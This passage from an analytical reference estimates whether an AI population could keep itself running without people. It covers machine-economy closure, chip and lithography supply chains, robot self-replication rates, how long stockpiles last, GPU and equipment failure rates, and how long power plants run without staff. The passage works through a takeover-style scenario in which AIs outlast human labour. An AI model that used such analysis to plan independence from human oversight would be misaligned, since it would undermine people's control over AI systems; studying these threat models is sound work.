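This makes the size of the seed factory important. If the smallest workable chip plant weighed 10,000 tons, for example, it would add 0.1% to what has to be copied in an economy with 10 million tons of machinery. A 100-ton seed factory would have to make a hundred times its own weight before it had its first chip. Freitas and Gilbreath wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown, and none of the later designs discussed here establishes it either.

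### How much production an import can support

Let c be the closure of a production system by mass. If it produces P tons a year, it has to import (1 − c) × P tons. A flow of imports M can therefore support

P = M / (1 − c)

Friedman used this relation when he noted that 96% closure would cut the material shipped to the Moon by a factor of 25. The table applies it to the NASA factories after ten working years, when 512 of them would make 51,200 tons a year.

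| Closure | Production per ton imported | Imports needed each year | Production with no imports and no stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tons | 5,120 tons | 0 |
| 96% | 25 tons | 2,048 tons | 0 |
| 99% | 100 tons | 512 tons | 0 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 tons | 51 tons | 0 |
| 100% | No limit | 0 | 51,200 tons |

Leverage rises smoothly, but the last column jumps. The example with 1,000 automated tasks has the same jump, because a missing vitamin part stops production just as a missing essential task does. The last column assumes the factory cannot run at all without its vitamins. If they were helpful but not essential, as a better grade of lubricant might be, production would fall by less without them.

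Even at 99% closure, imports also have to double each time the industry doubles. Metzger and colleagues found that without local chip-making, the chips alone would become too expensive to launch within a few decades. High closure delays this problem but doesn't remove it.

Parts are easier to replace than tasks in some ways. A repair has to happen where the fault is, but a part can come from storage, a rival supplier or an older process that makes a worse version. An AI population that had the Earth to itself would have no rival suppliers to buy from.

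Closure can also jump because products depend on one another in loops. In a hypothetical economy with six products, robots make steel, machine tools need steel and chips, and robots need machine tools and chips. Chips need robots and lithography machines, and lithography machines need machine tools, chips and mirrors. People make the mirrors. The products that could continue without people are those left after striking out the mirrors and then, repeatedly, every product that needs something already struck out. This removes the lithography machines first, then chips, then machine tools and robots, and finally steel. Machines make five of the six products, but none of the six could be produced indefinitely without people. If machine tools could grind the mirrors, production of all six could continue without people.

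### Who makes the machines that make chips

The Dutch company ASML is the only company that sells lithography machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light, which chipmakers use for the finest circuits. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, and ASML buys from about 5,000 suppliers. The German company Zeiss is the only source of the mirrors, and another German company, Trumpf, makes the lasers. If machines could do all the work at 99% of those suppliers, about 50 would still need people.

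The supply of some materials is almost as concentrated. Most of the purest quartz, used in crucibles for melting silicon, comes from around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. The Japanese food company Ajinomoto makes nearly all of the insulating film inside the packages of high-performance processors.

An input with only one supplier today may still have alternatives. When Japan restricted exports of three chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Korean chipmakers found other suppliers and helped local firms make some of the chemicals. Ukraine purified about half of the neon that chipmakers used in their lasers until Russia invaded in 2022. Chipmakers then drew on their stocks, recycled more neon and bought it elsewhere. In both cases, as in Germany after it lost Russian gas, people found the substitutes, and factories elsewhere were still running.

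Lithography itself is harder to replace, but an older process exists. Although export controls kept the Chinese chipmaker SMIC from buying ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, it made fairly advanced chips by exposing each layer several times with older machines, which takes more steps and spoils more chips. ASML and the Japanese company Nikon both sell those older machines.

An AI population probably would not have to copy the most complicated machine in the chip industry. Metzger and colleagues expect the first lunar chips to have fewer transistors than chips from Earth, but to be good enough. The AI population could choose chips whose production requires the fewest different parts, much as NASA designers cut 84 elements to 18. A forecast that requires machines to reproduce ASML's best product may therefore put self-sufficiency too late, while one based on robots that can assemble other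 robots from bought parts would put it too early.

### Robots that make robots

Full closure would let a machine economy grow without people, and some researchers expect that growth to be fast. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect it to begin after AI has automated most mental work, because physical tasks are more varied and there is less data on them. They call their paper a rough research note and say they are not confident in its methods.

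In the first stage, AI coordinates whole projects and directs people who wear cameras and microphones, much as in the case Cotra and Lee discussed. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would double the average worker's output, that better-run organizations would triple it, and that former office workers taking up manual jobs would double it again. Together, these gains would multiply output about tenfold.

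A tenfold rise in output looks too high unless the machines improve as well. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between labor and machinery (σ) is 0.3 and a third of income goes to machinery. If the effective amount of labor rose tenfold while machinery stayed the same, output would rise by only 60%. If better organization also tripled what the machines produced, output would reach about 4.6 times its original level. In either case, the economy would depend on human manual labor as completely as before.

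In the second stage, robots gradually take over all physical work, including making more robots. A network of factories would make the new robots together, rather than each robot copying itself. Metzger and colleagues similarly imagine one laboratory making chips for the whole Moon. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the robot population would first double in about a year. The number of industrial robots worldwide last doubled over six years.

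An appendix in the newsletter version, Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, derives that figure in two ways. One starts from American manufacturing, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the appendix prints billions). At that rate, capital could reproduce itself in about two years, and AI management might make that two to four times faster.

The other assumes a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, six times what an American manual worker earns, because it works day and night and more productively. It would pay for itself in five months. But new factories take one or two years to build, and building them in weeks would be very expensive. This raises the estimate to a year or two, and savings on labor then lower it. The appendix's final estimate is "a few years", longer than the main text suggests.

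Doublings would then speed up as robots got cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot population. They also estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion humanoids. That is a billion times as many as had been built when they made the estimate, or 30 doublings.

| First doubling takes | Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Time for 30 doublings |
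|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 6 years |
| 2 years | 5 | 20 years |
| 1 year | Never | 30 years |

The times in the table are this reference's own calculations. Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate an upper limit on speed. They think very small machines might eventually double in days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

Like Jones and Tonetti's model, the calculation from American manufacturing treats all output as one kind of good, so furniture counts toward the doubling as much as lithography equipment does. In reality, the essential part whose supply grows slowest limits overall growth. If robots could double every year but chip plants only every three years, after nine years there could be 512 times as many robots but only 8 times as many chips. Robot makers could take chips from other buyers for a while, or design robots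 that need fewer.

The humanoid calculation depends on how long each robot lasts. A robot that pays for itself in five months but wears out after five only replaces itself, so the number of robots never grows. Davidson and Hadshar assume robots with human abilities at today's prices, an assumption on which Lee and Cotra disagree.

They also doubt that material shortages will stop the growth, because past economies found substitutes or mined deeper. But people did that work, so this history is a good guide only if AI can do it too.

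Fast growth could begin well before AI stops depending on people. The leverage formula also applies to labor if human labor is treated as the import. If 10 million workers did 1% of the work, the total would equal what a billion people could do, and if they did 0.1%, it would equal what 10 billion could do. Robots could multiply for years this way while the workers were still essential, and the growth would stop if those 10 million people left.

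## How long stored parts and existing hardware could last without new supply

A machine economy that lost its last essential workers could keep running for a while on stored parts and existing hardware. A factory that can't make bearings can run until its stock is used up, and a data center that can't get new chips can keep using the ones it has. AIs could therefore survive for years without people even if they couldn't yet do some essential step themselves. They would not be self-sufficient by Cotra's definition, which requires them to keep going indefinitely, but they could use those years to learn the missing step.

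### How long a store lasts

Suppose a system needs m tons a year of a part it can't make, and has S tons in store. If the need stays constant, the store lasts S/m years. If the need grows continuously at a rate g, the system will have used this much after T years:

m × (e^(gT) − 1) / g

The store runs out when that total equals S, so

T = ln(1 + gS/m) / g

Bartlett (1978), in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, derived this formula to show how long a fixed reserve lasts when consumption grows every year. The illustrative table applies it to a part of which the system initially needs 100 tons a year.

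| Yearly change in need | 1,000 tons in store | 10,000 tons in store |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 10% | Never runs out | Never runs out |
| Falls 5% | 14 years | Never runs out |
| None | 10 years | 100 years |
| Grows 10% | 6.9 years | 24 years |
| Grows 30% | 4.6 years | 11 years |

At 30% annual growth, a store ten times larger lasts less than seven years longer. Raising closure from 99% to 99.9% reduces what the system draws from the store, which extends the store's life as much as making it ten times larger. Shrinking the system helps most. If its need falls by 10% a year, it will never use more than 1,000 tons in total, but it will eventually dwindle to almost nothing.

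Some stores also spoil. If a share d of the store goes bad each year, the formula still works with g + d in place of g, so a store that loses 30% a year lasts 4.6 years even if the need is constant. Many photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals that chip plants use to print circuits, keep for a year or less, so no plant could stockpile enough of them for a decade.

Output stays normal while any stored parts remain and then drops to zero, so it gives no sign of the threshold until the parts run out. A data center without new chips would lose capacity gradually, because installed machines fail one by one.

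### How long AI chips keep working

Estimates of a chip's life run from one year to nine or more, mostly because people are measuring different things. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spread the cost of their hardware over five or six years, according to Fortune (2026), which reflects how long the hardware earns money. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* records that Amazon cut the figure for some servers from six years to five in 2025 because AI technology was moving faster. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips, claimed a life of eight years or more in October 2026 and attributed much of this to software updates, according to *Nvidia* (2026), a Russian news report.

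Rajgopal (2026) points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that the fact that old chips still work doesn't prove the accounting right. Conversely, a chip that is no longer profitable to run may still work, and an AI population with no competitors could keep using it.

*How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) lists chips that cloud companies retired after seven to nine years, none because they had stopped working. It also explains a widely quoted failure rate of about nine per 100 GPUs a year. That rate comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. It counts only the interruptions due to faulty GPUs or their memory, and most such errors clear with a restart. At Delta, a computing cluster at the University of Illinois, staff physically replaced only 0.36% of one GPU model a year and 0.82% of a newer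 one. The second figure is based on two cards replaced in five months, so the true rate could be several times higher.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) assumes a far higher rate of 30% a year, because GPUs in the Titan supercomputer lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. That is hard to reconcile with *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical study of the same machine, which found that 4,220 of 19,319 GPUs (22%) had a failure of either main kind over Titan's nearly seven years. At 30% a year, 59% would have failed within three years. The 2.8 years is probably the average age at failure of only the GPUs that failed.

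The table shows how many chips would still work at each rate if nobody replaced any.

| Chips lost per year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36% (Delta, older model) | 98% | 96% | 93% |
| 0.82% (Delta, newer model) | 96% | 92% | 85% |
| 9% (Llama 3 interruptions, read as dead cards) | 64% | 41% | 17% |
| 30% (*GATE*) | 22% | 5% | 0.2% |

The upper rows assume that chips don't fail faster as they age, which nobody has checked over 20 years. Data on hard disks is mildly encouraging. In 2023 the storage company Backblaze found that its 6-terabyte drives, which were on average more than 8.6 years old, failed less often than its drives of any other size.

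Whether an AI population survives can depend on the assumed rate of chip loss. The earlier fleet of six million chips shrank because it lost a million a year and its unaided factories made only 100,000. If it lost 0.82% a year, it would need about 49,000 replacements annually, so it would grow even with the same factories.

### Data centers that nobody repairs

In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed steel tube holding 864 servers off the Orkney Islands in Scotland and left it there for two years. Microsoft reported that the servers failed at one-eighth the rate of those on land. TechRadar, which gives the number of servers as 855, reported that eight failed, or about 0.5% a year. The team suspected that filling the tube with dry nitrogen and having nobody inside to bump into things helped. It planned to leave failed servers switched off in such data centers and replace the whole set about every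 five years.

This is the best evidence that computers can run for years without a repair crew. But the servers gave off much less heat than racks of AI chips do, and their power came from shore.

Leaving dead chips in place also works better for running models than for training them. Each running copy of a model needs only a limited group of chips, so losing one chip stops one copy. Training a large model usually requires all the chips to work together, so one failure can stop the whole run. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Meta would see a failure every 18 minutes at that scale. If everything stopped for ten minutes each time, the chips would do useful work 44% of the time. Meta's new method restarts only the affected group, which raises the figure to 80%.

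Software already does a lot of the diagnosis. When Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, their tool identified the faulty server 97.8% of the time. Engineers still had to trace the faults that silently corrupted calculations. In one training run, such faults on seven servers caused 37 interruptions, and each investigation took several hours to several days.

Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, found that many errors on the Delta supercomputer needed someone to reset a GPU or reboot a server. One memory error went on for 17 days because nobody was monitoring for it. They estimate that a larger system would need 5% to 20% spare capacity to keep running through failures. An AI with access to the controls could do most of the resets.

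*ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failures at 2% to 5% a month, many of which needed repair by the vendor. Without those repairs, half the equipment would be out of action after one to three years. If that rate is typical, boards, cables and power supplies would fail long before most of the chips, and a repairer who could replace them would be more useful than a large stock of spare GPUs.

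### The equipment around the chips

The figures below for cooling, power equipment and robots are typical design lives and ratings, and real equipment can last years longer or shorter. The disk figure comes from Backblaze (2026), and the switch figure is based on monthly rates at Alibaba reported in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

| Equipment | Lifetime or failure rate | Common cause of failure | Who repairs it now |
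|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disks | 1.4% fail a year | Worn mechanical parts | Data-center staff |
| Network switches | About 0.6% a year | Crashes, hardware faults | Data-center staff |
| Cooling pumps and chillers | 15 to 25 years | Bearings, leaks, clogging | Contractors |
| Large transformers | About 40 years | Aging insulation | Utility crews and the maker |
| Solar panels | 25 to 30 years | Weather, slow loss of output | Contractors |
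| Solar inverters | 10 to 15 years | Electronics, fans | Contractors or the maker |
| Grid batteries | 10 to 15 years | Chemical aging | The supplier's technicians |
| Wind turbines | 20 to 25 years | Gearboxes, bearings, blades | Technicians who climb the tower |
| Hydroelectric plants | 50 years or more | Worn turbines, silt | Plant staff |
| Robot joint gears | 6,000 to 10,000 hours at full rated load | Worn gears and bearings | Maintenance staff or the maker |

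These lifetimes depend on routine care. In Meta's data, cooling caused only two of 678 interruptions, but people were maintaining the cooling throughout.

The robots have the shortest lives, and the AIs would need them to repair everything else. Makers usually rate joint gears by the time at which one in ten has failed. If a humanoid robot works 28 such joints at full load until their rated age, the chance that at least one has failed is 95%. Standard bearing formulas give roughly eight times the life at half the load, so robots that worked gently could last for years. A large store of joint gears would still be among the first things an AI population needed.

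### Which power plants run without staff

Most of this hardware would stop within a day without electricity. A power engineer who wrote as Una for *The Straight Dope*, a question-and-answer column, estimated how long North American power plants would run if everyone suddenly stopped working. Una was answering a reader's question about zombies, but based the estimate on months spent in control rooms and conversations with plant operators.

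| Plant | Time until it stops, with nobody there | Likely reason | Fuel at the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12 to 18 hours | Unanswered alarms, empty bunkers | 45 to 60 days, in a pile that bulldozers move |
| Natural gas | 1 to 3 days | Falling pipeline pressure | Little or none |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | A step that requires an operator | More than a year |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Equipment failure | Weeks or months of water |

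The grid would probably fail sooner than many of the plants, since each failure strains the rest. Una guessed that most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24 hours. The estimates date from soon after the blackout of August 2003, when coal supplied about half of American electricity. Coal now supplies about a sixth, and wind and solar supply slightly more.

Power plants are harder to restart than to keep running. They need grid power for the pumps and controls used to start them, according to *Hydropower Plants as Black Start Resources* (Gracia, O'Connor and colleagues, 2019). Nuclear plants also use grid power to cool their fuel after a shutdown, though they have backup power on site, according to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency. Some coal and nuclear plants then take more than half a day to reach full output, according to EIA's *About 25% of U.S. power plants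 can start up within an hour* (2020). Hydroelectric plants are well suited to restarting a dead grid because they need little power to start.

Una's figures assume that nobody answers the alarms, which came every one to three hours at a typical coal plant. An AI that already ran the control-room software could answer many of them. Una's scenario in which operators get some warning, and so cut off less important areas and split the grid into islands, is probably a better guide to that case. Coal plants could then stretch their fuel for six months or more at reduced output, nuclear plants could run for perhaps a year or more, and hydroelectric plants could run until an essential part failed.

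Solar panels with batteries need neither fuel nor daily attention. But many existing solar farms shut down automatically when the grid does, so someone would have to install batteries and inverters that can run a site alone. With that equipment, a farm that averages 25 megawatts could power about 20,000 chips at 1.2 kilowatts each, including cooling. So the AIs' first week would depend largely on what they or their owners had installed beforehand.

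### Whether the missing step comes in time

Once power is secure, the machines have to learn the missing step before the stored parts run out. Suppose that takes ten years on average, with the same chance of success at every moment until it happens. If the parts last ten years, the chance of learning the step in time is 63%. If the AI population grows by 30% a year, the same parts last 4.6 years and the chance falls to 37%. Growth would improve the odds only if the extra AIs cut the average wait by more than half, and they might not if the delay came from building and testing equipment. A chip plant takes two years or more to build, even with experienced crews.

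If one step is not yet automated and its store lasts 20 years, the chance of automating it before the store runs out is 86%. With three such steps, the chance of automating all of them in time falls to 65%.

Planners can't stock a part they don't expect to need. The two main kinds of GPU failure on the Titan supercomputer came from failing resistors on the circuit boards, according to *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023). A planner who had stocked only the expensive parts would have had no spare resistors. Taking parts from broken machines would not have helped much either, because the other boards had the same resistors.

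Averages also understate the problem for parts that seldom fail. Suppose a site uses 1,000 kinds of part, and each kind fails once, on average, over the whole period. With one spare of each, about a quarter of the kinds would run out. Even with five spares of each, there is a 45% chance that at least one kind would run out. If that part is essential, the site would stop with most of its spares unused. A workshop that could make rough versions of many parts would protect against this much better than storing more spares.

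A second objection is that the tacit knowledge Lee worries about isn't stored with the parts. If AIs had to learn it by trial and error, they would ruin some of the parts in the process. If they ruined a part in half their attempts, a ten-year store would last five years. If they had practiced while the technicians were still there and ruined only one part in twenty, it would last nine and a half.
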